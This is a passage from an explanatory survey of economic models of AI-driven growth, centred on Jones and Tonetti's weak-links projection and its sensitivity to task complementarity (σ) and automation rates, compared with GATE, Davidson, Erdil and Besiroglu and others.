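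If a project requires five such choices in a row and nobody can spot a mistake until the end, the better judge gets all five right 27 percent of the time and the worse one only 8 percent. Judgment is therefore most likely to be a weak link where tests are slow, expensive or impossible, as in long clinical trials or research on the safety of AI systems more capable than today's. A shortage of compute would also make judgment more valuable in AI research, because each wasted experiment would use up a larger share of the compute available.

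Studies of published science can't settle the matter. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study of natural science papers which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. The range may have narrowed because people use AI mostly where data are plentiful, which would be a failure of human judgment as much as of AI's. They also cite research finding that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, led scientists to study more proteins whose structure had been unknown.

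A better test would be to have people and AI each choose projects from the same pool, then fund both sets along with a random selection and compare the results some years later. If the projects people chose did clearly better, and running more of the AI's choices couldn't close the gap at a similar cost, human judgment would be a weak link.

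## A growth projection built on weak links

Most of the models of research described so far show what could happen under assumed rates of automation. Jones and Tonetti instead estimate how much automation contributed to US growth after 1950, then use the results to project income over the coming decades. Most of the figures that follow come from their March 2026 draft, which they labeled preliminary. They released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

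### Why switching a task to machines adds nothing at first

Suppose a weld costs 60 cents by hand, and the cost by machine has gradually fallen to 60 cents. A firm that switches at that point saves nothing at first. But if the machine improves by 3.6 percent a year while its rent stays the same, a weld costs about 42 cents ten years later. The gain comes from relying on a machine that improves faster than the worker.

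One answer to how much growth comes from automation is therefore zero. Jones and Tonetti compare the question to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. New firms contribute almost nothing if Google counts as new only in its first year, and a great deal if it counts as new forever.

The result depends on machine costs falling smoothly. An AI model that could do a task for a tenth of a worker's cost at release would raise productivity as soon as firms adopted it, so this kind of accounting may miss part of the gain from AI.

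With smooth automation, the accounting formula is

TFP growth = general technology + people's improvement + capital's income share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

"Improvement" here means the yearly growth in how productive people or machines are at the tasks they already do. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's income share averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti derive the other terms from the productivity of labor as a whole, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. By concentrating workers on fewer tasks, automation contributed x/(1−σ) to that growth, where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, automation's contribution is 2.4 percentage points, which leaves about −0.1 for general technology and people's improvement combined. To account for the growth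 in TFP, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Automation also spread capital over more tasks, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, so the productivity of capital as a whole fell by 1.0 percent a year even though machines kept improving.

### Measuring automation with a chatbot

The least reliable number in this calculation is the automation rate, x, which comes from ChatGPT's task lists. Jones and Tonetti had considered having research assistants search the literature on each industry instead. They told ChatGPT to list only tasks that people could do in principle and that producers have needed since at least 1950. ChatGPT then estimated how far firms had automated each task at various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

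Leaving out tasks that didn't exist in 1950 probably makes automation look faster than it was. Protecting a company's network from hackers, for example, is a large new source of human work. Jones and Tonetti could reply that it is a new way of doing an old task, guarding the firm's property. But if it is a new task, the human share of work has shrunk less than one would estimate from the chatbot's lists.

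If the automation rate were half as high, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, since 0.1 is only a lower bound, but the accounting would no longer show it. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error. Repeating it would measure how consistent the chatbot is, but checking its accuracy would require independent records of when firms automated particular tasks.

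### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti measure automation's contribution over a longer period by asking what would have happened if machines had taken over none of the tasks that people still did in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical rate, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Because σ is below one, spending shifts away from those tasks as they become cheap. Capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, when the actual share was 42 percent, so further improvements in machines add almost nothing to output.

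At σ = 0.3, this removes at least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business. TFP would have risen by roughly 12 percent over the 73 years instead of about 140 percent. At σ = 0.1, the loss is at least 57 percent of growth. At σ = 0.5, it is 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen.

The loss is larger when tasks are easier to substitute because, as the earlier check on high values of σ showed, the same automation rate accounts for more of past growth at a higher σ. At a σ of 0.5, it accounts for more than all of that growth. If the automation rate were half as high, the 87 percent would shrink to less than 5 percent, because the gap between machines and people would almost vanish.

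Automation's share of past growth also depends on the industry and the starting date. Freezing automation in 1987 removes 20 percent of later TFP growth in computer manufacturing and about half in retail, software and car making. According to a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, automation accounted for around half of past growth.

For all these figures, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people would have improved at the same rates as before even if automation had stopped. But inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would surely have put more effort into helping people do them, so the true loss would probably have been smaller.

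### How ideas, automation and output reinforce one another

For the projection, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that makes both machines and people more productive. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, which raises output. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. But new ideas become much harder to find as the stock grows (φ is −2, in the notation used earlier for research).

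Jones and Tonetti fit the model to two sets of data. In the private-business version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the economy as a whole since 1950. In the computer version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in computer manufacturing. In both versions, people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. Each version can end in any of the three ways described earlier: full automation, a permanent human share (here 3 percent of tasks), or a human share that shrinks toward zero. Jones and Tonetti use the shrinking share as their baseline.

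| | Private business | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with a constant 2% trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 7 times as high in 2050 |
| If people always keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls toward 0.5% | Growth eventually falls toward 0.5% |
| Otherwise | Growth keeps rising | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

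In the private-business version, the three endings look the same for about 75 years, so growth over the next few decades couldn't show which one is right. People did about 19 percent of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate of automation, that share would take about 110 years to fall to 3 percent. Until the share gets close to 3 percent, whether those last tasks can ever be automated makes little difference.

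The dates in the computer version can't be taken literally, because the simulation begins in 2020 and the US economy has not grown by 4 to 6 percent a year since then. If the same process began in 2027, income would become infinite before about 2067. "Infinite" here means growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or land, stops it.

Some of the acceleration in the private-business version may have little to do with automation. General technology and people's improvement add up to −0.1 percent a year, so assuming that people improve by 0.5 percent implies that general technology gets worse by 0.6 percent. Jones and Tonetti let this decline fade slowly to zero, which alone would raise growth by about 0.6 points, compared with a total projected increase of about half a point by 2075.

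History also provides little evidence of the model's feedback loop, in which more ideas speed up automation and faster automation produces more ideas. The chatbot's estimates imply that firms automated 1.6 percent of the remaining human tasks a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7 percent after that. The projected acceleration comes from the model's structure, not from a trend in the data.

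Other simplifications probably make the projection too slow. Coey objects, for example, that research in the model can't target the weak links. But the historical automation rate already reflects targeted research, since firms have always had reasons to work on their most expensive tasks. The objection is therefore strongest if AI makes research easier to aim at particular tasks, or if the rewards for automating the last human tasks grow much larger than in the past.

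The model also has no separate feedback from AI to AI research. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so an AI company can't automate its laboratories before hospitals automate nursing. Letting AI research automate first could matter a great deal, as it did in the six-year explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulated. The computer version partly makes up for the omission by making all machines improve faster, but AI research still can't automate sooner than the rest of the economy.

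### The condition for explosive growth

Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In the private-business version, 1 percent more output funds enough research to raise the stock of ideas by a third of a percent in the long run. Those ideas make machines about 1.4 percent more productive and people about 0.2 percent more productive. After firms have automated more tasks and bought more machines, output per person is 0.95 percent higher, so Φ is 0.95.

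That extra output pays for more research, which raises output by another 0.90 percent, and so on. When Φ is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the total is finite. With population growth of n, income per person eventually grows at a rate of

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, growth rises to 19 percent a year, although it takes far more than a century to get there. When Φ is above one, as in the computer version, where it is 2.06, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

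Φ can also be approximated from historical data:

Φ ≈ (ψ + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here ψ is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the automation rate and g is the growth rate of total output. The numerator measures how fast better workers and automation raise output per person, and the denominator measures how fast the research budget grows. With ψ at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, g at 3 percent and σ at 0.3, Φ is about 0.98, close to the 0.95 from the full model.

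Φ reaches one when x/(1−σ) equals 2.5 percent, which happens when σ is 0.32. The assumed σ of 0.3 is therefore just below the threshold between growth that settles down and growth that explodes. The table shows Φ for other values of σ and x, holding ψ and g fixed. A full recalibration would change other parameters too.

| σ | x = 0.85% (half the estimate) | x = 1.7% (private business) | x = 4% (computers) |
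|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

A rough recalibration gives a similar threshold. Jones and Tonetti report how much faster machines improved than people at several values of σ. With those gaps in the model's exact formula and capital's long-run income share held at 36 percent, Φ is about 0.7 at σ = 0.1, 0.95 at σ = 0.3 and 1.4 at σ = 0.5. Φ reaches one when σ is about 0.33.

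The evidence on σ is far too imprecise to distinguish 0.30 from 0.32, or even from 0.5. The value of ψ is also uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti chose it by judgment. If people didn't improve at their tasks at all, Φ would not reach one until σ was 0.43. But at the computer industry's automation rate, Φ is above one even at σ = 0, so weak links can delay the explosion but not prevent it, unless some tasks always need people.

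Crossing the line makes little difference at first. Jones and Tonetti give a simplified formula for the number of years until income becomes infinite, 1/((Φ−1) × initial growth). With Φ at 1.3 and initial growth of 2 percent, it gives about 170 years. For the computer version, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes nearly 40 because firms need time to automate the remaining weak links. A small error in σ could therefore completely change the projection for 2200 while hardly affecting the one for 2040.

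### How the projection changed between versions

In the January version, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, and growth eventually exploded in their baseline. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, and growth instead slowly approached 19 percent. Yet projected income in 2060 fell only from 19 to 13 percent above trend, and in 2040 only from 4 to 3 percent.

Later changes went the other way. In slides from May, Jones put income in 2060 at 15 percent above trend if automation continues as in the past. In the faster scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", projected growth by 2040 rose from nearly 10 percent in the March version to 13 percent, and projected income in 2050 rose from 7.4 to 23.5 times its trend level.

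σ may have fallen again in the meantime. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, gives the paper's σ as 0.2 and its automation rate as about 2 percent. With those values and the same ψ and g, Φ is almost exactly one. Raising the automation rate by 0.3 points is thus enough to offset a fall in σ from 0.3 to 0.2, so improving the estimate of automation may be as useful as improving the estimate of σ.

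### Would AI break the historical pattern?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because robots may be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. On this view, σ among human tasks soon stops mattering because few essential tasks will still need people. Bayesian Investor also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

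Bayesian Investor is right that a rate estimated from tractors, assembly lines and office computers may be a poor guide to systems that can learn many tasks at once. But the post also attributes the slow growth in the paper almost entirely to the low σ, which doesn't fit the Φ formula. Starting from the private-business values, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ by a third, while raising the automation rate to that of the computer industry more than doubles it. The larger effect of the automation rate supports the post's focus on how soon robots arrive. The robot forecast relies largely on extending recent progress in cognitive tasks to physical ones. Bayesian Investor also expects energy limits to become important once human work no longer is.

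Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, about twice the growth in Jones and Tonetti's private-business version around 2040 and about half the growth in their computer version. One can therefore accept rapid progress in AI without accepting the computer version, which also requires machines across the whole economy to improve that fast.

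Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of "A.I. and Our Economic Future", also thinks the likely outcome is between a dramatic acceleration and business as usual. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the car and the internet spread. AI could therefore leave growth unchanged too. Growth might even have slowed without such inventions, in which case AI may be just the next one needed to maintain it. Jones considers both extremes possible over the next 25 to 30 years, but thinks growth could exceed 5 percent once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links.

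Jones has been an employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026. According to the article's author note, the company first contacted Jones only after the article was in proofs. The job is therefore not a strong reason to distrust the article, though it is relevant to anything Jones has written since.

Projections of GDP also leave out some of what people care about. Conversable Economist suggests that longer and healthier lives could matter more than AI's effect on output. In the abstract of the original article, Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers sooner. Large benefits require machines to take over almost every task, but someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system. An economy could face that danger while it was still growing at close to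 2 percent.

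## How other AI growth models depend on assumed complementarity

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their March draft. Most other models of AI and growth also treat tasks as complements, but with a higher σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts σ between 0.5 and 0.67 in three of them: a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, Epoch AI's GATE model, and the model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. The difference matters most when automation is nearly complete. With 90 percent of tasks automated and displaced workers doing the rest, the ceiling on output is 27 times the starting level at σ = 0.3 and 1,000 times at σ = 0.67.

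The higher values come from economy-wide estimates of substitution between capital and labor, which are upper bounds on σ in Jones and Tonetti's model. A value of 0.6 is therefore toward the optimistic end of the evidence.

### A temporary burst of growth

Output can grow very fast for a while even if some tasks always need people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that if the ceiling on output is far above today's level, the economy has to grow quickly for years to reach it.

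If the economy reaches the 27-fold ceiling in 20 years, output grows by an average of 18 percent a year over that period, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy in recent years. Afterward, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If displaced workers stayed idle, the ceiling would be only 2.7 times the starting output, and growth over the 20 years would average 5 percent.

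Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" in any year when world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak, whether or not growth keeps speeding up. If AI can do most or all work, they put the chance of this by 2100 at about even. To reach 30 percent growth through automation alone, firms would have to automate about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks each year at σ = 0.3, 12 percent at 0.5 and 8 percent at 0.67. This assumes that machines are immediately plentiful at every task they take over. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US firms automated 1.7 percent a year after 1950, so even at σ = 0.67, automation would have to be about five times as fast as in the past.

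The range of σ that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, 0.45 to 0.87, also comes from a review of capital-labor estimates. If people keep 10 percent of tasks, the ceiling is 66 times the starting output at 0.45 and about 49 million times at 0.87. The second figure is so high that something else, such as the number of machines, would limit output first, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. For example, if AI added only nine times as much work as people now do on each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold.

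They suggest that a σ below one third is probably unrealistically low, but Jones and Tonetti's baseline is below one third. If σ is one third and people keep a quarter of all tasks, output can rise to at most 8 times its starting level. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a rise of about this size explosive if it takes less than a decade. But an eightfold rise over ten years averages 23 percent a year, and the rise would have to take less than eight years to average 30 percent.

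In Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks as the largest training run grows, until it can do all of them. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reruns the model with a permanent limit on the share of tasks that AI can automate.

| Limit on automation | Double-digit growth of world output | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of tasks | Without end, starting in 2037 | 85% a year |
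| 99% | 63 years, starting in 2037 | 81% |
| 95% | 47 years, starting in 2037 | 71% |
| 90% | 34 years, starting in 2038 | 60% |
| 80% | 14 years, starting in 2038 | 44% |
| 60% | 10 years, starting in 2038 | 23% |
| 40% | 5 years, starting in 2044 | 12% |
| 20% | Never | 6% |

With a 90 percent limit, double-digit growth lasts 34 years. Growth of just 10 percent a year over that period would multiply output 26-fold, which is close to the ceiling at σ = 0.3. A burst that lasts this long and peaks at 60 percent therefore needs a higher σ, or large gains from something other than automation.

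The burst is much smaller if AI can't do physical work. The 40 percent limit is close to Barnett's estimate that people could do 34 percent of tasks remotely, and it allows only about five years of double-digit growth.

### How hard the last tasks are to automate

The size of the burst also depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the others. At σ = 0.5, if machines take over 1 percent of the original task list each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year at first, 4 percent when half the tasks remain, and 20 percent when a tenth remain. If machines instead take over 1 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at about 2 percent.

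Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) follows the first pattern. It makes automation depend on "effective compute", meaning the computing power used for AI, adjusted for better algorithms. Machines can do 10 percent of tasks at the start. Once effective compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase automates about another 15 percent of all tasks, and automation continues at the same rate until machines can do everything.

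With the default settings, matching one worker takes a tenth of a cent's worth of 2025 chips at the easiest task and about $1 million worth at the hardest. The higher cost delays the use of AI for difficult tasks, but it falls as chips and algorithms improve.

The default σ in GATE is about 0.61, and users can choose values from 0.17 to 0.83. Suppose the supply of work becomes unlimited in a third of tasks and stays the same in the others. Total labor input, which combines all the tasks, rises by 8 percent at the lowest σ, by 87 percent at the default and 7.6-fold at the highest. If 5 percent of tasks were never automated and workers could move freely into them, labor input could rise about 2,000-fold at the default σ but only 72-fold at a σ of 0.3.

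In its GATE model, Epoch AI uses estimates of capital-labor substitution to set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. But the model combines labor with capital other than chips in a Cobb-Douglas function, so enough AI work can make up for any shortage of trucks or buildings. The same estimates suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

GATE's default run produces 23 percent growth in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the model's findings as early results that need more investigation. The figure is high partly because GATE has a single planner who knows how fast automation will advance and counts every benefit of research, so investment is very high from the start. Displaced workers also move to other tasks without delay.

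Optional settings in GATE relax these assumptions. One makes the planner unsure whether automation will stop short of 100 percent, which can reduce investment long before the answer is known. Doubts about the last tasks can therefore slow growth even if machines eventually do them all. But GATE leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which could make its projections too low.

Korinek and Suh compare both patterns of automation in one model. They measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do it. If complexity has no upper bound, some tasks always remain for people. In one such scenario, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. If complexity has an upper bound, machines eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening within 20 years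 or within five. Growth is up to ten times as fast as in the unbounded scenario, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

Korinek and Suh argue for a bound because the human brain has finite computing power. This is a good reason to expect that machines could eventually do any human task, though it doesn't show how soon or at what cost. Society may also choose to keep some tasks for people, and Korinek and Suh give the work of priests and judges as examples.

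σ has less effect in this model when capital is limited. Suppose there is ten times as much capital as labor, a unit of either does the same amount of work, and output would be 1 if people did every task. Automating half of the tasks then raises output to 2.4 at σ = 0.2, 3.6 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.67. Automating 91 percent raises it to 11 at any σ, because there is then just enough capital to do as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one. Further automation adds nothing until people build more machines.

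A few very hard tasks may only delay full automation. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* also tests versions of Davidson's model in which 10 to 50 percent of tasks need a thousand to a billion times more computation than the rest. Peak growth falls from 109 percent to between 35 and 75 percent. Double-digit growth begins in 2037 or 2038 instead of 2035, but full automation then takes another 6 to 41 years instead of five.

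### When AI can't act on the physical world

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they require much thought. The model uses Oberfield and Raval's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in manufacturing, which is between 0.5 and 0.7, as the elasticity between the two sectors.

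At these values, each addition to AI raises output by less than the one before, which Kording and Marinescu call "intelligence saturation". If intelligence initially accounts for half of all costs and becomes unlimited while physical output stays fixed, total output rises by 35 percent at σ = 0.3, doubles at 0.5, and reaches five times its initial level at 0.7. If the sectors were substitutes, total output could grow without limit even with physical output fixed.

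In the baseline simulation, automating intelligence tasks first raises wages and then lowers them, as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise and then level off. A higher σ between the sectors increases the gain in output but makes the eventual fall in wages steeper, because AI products can replace more of what physical workers make.

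Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that returns to human intelligence diminish. For example, cognitive ability declines slightly as income rises among the very highest earners. Comparisons between people are weak evidence about the value of billions of additional hours of machine work, so the case for saturation depends mainly on the need for physical inputs. AI that designs and operates robots could increase those inputs too.

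### Machines that build machines

Only some tasks affect how fast the stock of machines can grow. Chips, robots, factories and power plants help people build more machines, while haircuts and therapy sessions do not. If no step in making machines needed people, the machine stock could keep multiplying even if everyone insisted on human therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if a preference for human services held back GDP.

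They also calculate how fast a fully automated economy could expand. In 2023, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 by their central estimate. At that price, the economy could grow 30 percent a year by investing about 20 percent of its output. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the upper end of the range they cite, the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, but chips have become cheaper since 2023. The calculation does not use σ between human and automated tasks.

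*Explosive growth from substitution* compares this expansion to the Industrial Revolution, when land was the traditional weak link. Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, yet land rents barely rose, which suggests that land had become less essential. This was probably because coal replaced wood and other energy from the land.

According to the same post, AI could free growth from its dependence on labor if AI services make up most of the economy and their supply chain uses very little labor. The post finds no serious estimate of how much labor that supply chain uses, from chip design to electricity generation. One essential human step could slow the expansion. For example, if building data centers always took human electricians, the supply of electricians would eventually limit the number of machines.

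Even without such a step, GDP might grow slowly because it still includes human services. Suppose the output of machine-made goods doubles every two years for 20 years, so it grows about 1,000-fold. Human-only services start at half of consumer spending, their output stays constant, and σ is 0.5. Total consumption rises by a third in the first two years but only doubles over the 20 years. In the last two years it grows by 0.1 percent. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example, in which writing becomes 100 times as fast but the economy only doubles because it also needs buildings.

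Erdil and Besiroglu show that in this kind of economy, GDP grows at the same rate as consumers' utility, so the slowdown reflects how little people gain from the extra goods. But GDP also includes investment, and would grow faster for as long as people used much of the output to build more machines. If they didn't, complementarity would shrink the AI sector's share of the economy, and the first of the post's two conditions would fail.

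The result depends heavily on how much people spend on human-only services. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human work for only 5 to 10 percent of tasks. At their preferred σ of 0.7, output could then rise 2,000-fold to 22,000-fold. At 0.3, it could rise 27-fold to 72-fold, which is still enough for decades of rapid growth.

### Energy, land and regulation

Once machines can build machines, something other than human work may become the weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. By their estimate, output could grow about 100-fold before reaching these limits, even without better efficiency. Growth of that size over 20 years would average 26 percent a year.

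The speed of construction will probably limit growth before the supply of sunlight does. The fastest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China's growth as it caught up with richer countries, at around 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent at its peak. AI and robots might speed up construction, but growth of 30 percent a year would still be twice that peak.

Regulation may slow construction too. The Gradient notes that housing, energy, transportation and health care make up more than a third of US GDP, and that all four are regulated and involve complex physical work. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

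Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the potential gains are so large. They point out that England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. Keeping a technology inside one country is hard, as this example shows, but a country can easily avoid using one for decades, as it has with the Underground. World output could still grow quickly if a few willing countries could make everything that machine production needs.

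### Smaller gains over ten years

Complementarity can also affect much more modest forecasts. Anthropic (2026) studied how people used its chatbot Claude in November 2025 and how often Claude succeeded. According to a summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), the company had earlier estimated that widespread AI use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over a decade. Allowing for failed tasks reduces the gain to 1.2 points based on chatbot conversations, or to 1.0 based on use through Anthropic's programming interface.

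A low σ could reduce the gain by a similar amount. Suppose the original 1.8 points came from making a tenth of all work six times as fast, with σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the same improvement adds 1.2 points a year if workers move the time they save to other tasks, and 0.9 if they don't.

The reduction would be smaller if AI helped with more kinds of work. Making half of all work 43 percent faster also adds 1.8 points at σ = 1, but it adds 1.6 at σ = 0.5 even if nobody moves. So far, the use of Claude is fairly concentrated, with computer and mathematical tasks making up about a third of it.

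### The models compared

The last column combines published results with calculations from the ceiling formulas.

| Model | σ | How automation proceeds | Main result | With a lower σ or permanent human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.5–0.67 | AI does more tasks as training runs grow | Growth peaks at 85% a year and stays in double digits | If people keep 10% of tasks, growth peaks at 60% and drops below 10% after 2072 |
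| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.45–0.87 | Partial or full, at various speeds | An even chance of 30% growth by 2100 if AI can do most or all work | At σ = ⅓ with 25% human tasks, output can rise 8-fold |
| *GATE* | 0.61 (range 0.17–0.83) | Each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about 15% of all tasks | 23% growth in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely | If people keep 5% of tasks, labor input can rise 2,000-fold at the default σ and 72-fold at 0.3 |
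| Korinek and Suh | 0.5–0.67 | A constant fraction of remaining tasks each year, or all tasks within 5 to 20 years | Growth as in the past, or up to ten times as fast | With limited capital, a lower σ delays the gains from automation |
| Kording and Marinescu | 0.5–0.7 between sectors | AI takes over intelligence tasks only | Gains from more AI level off | At σ = 0.3, unlimited intelligence adds 35% to output if it starts with half of costs |
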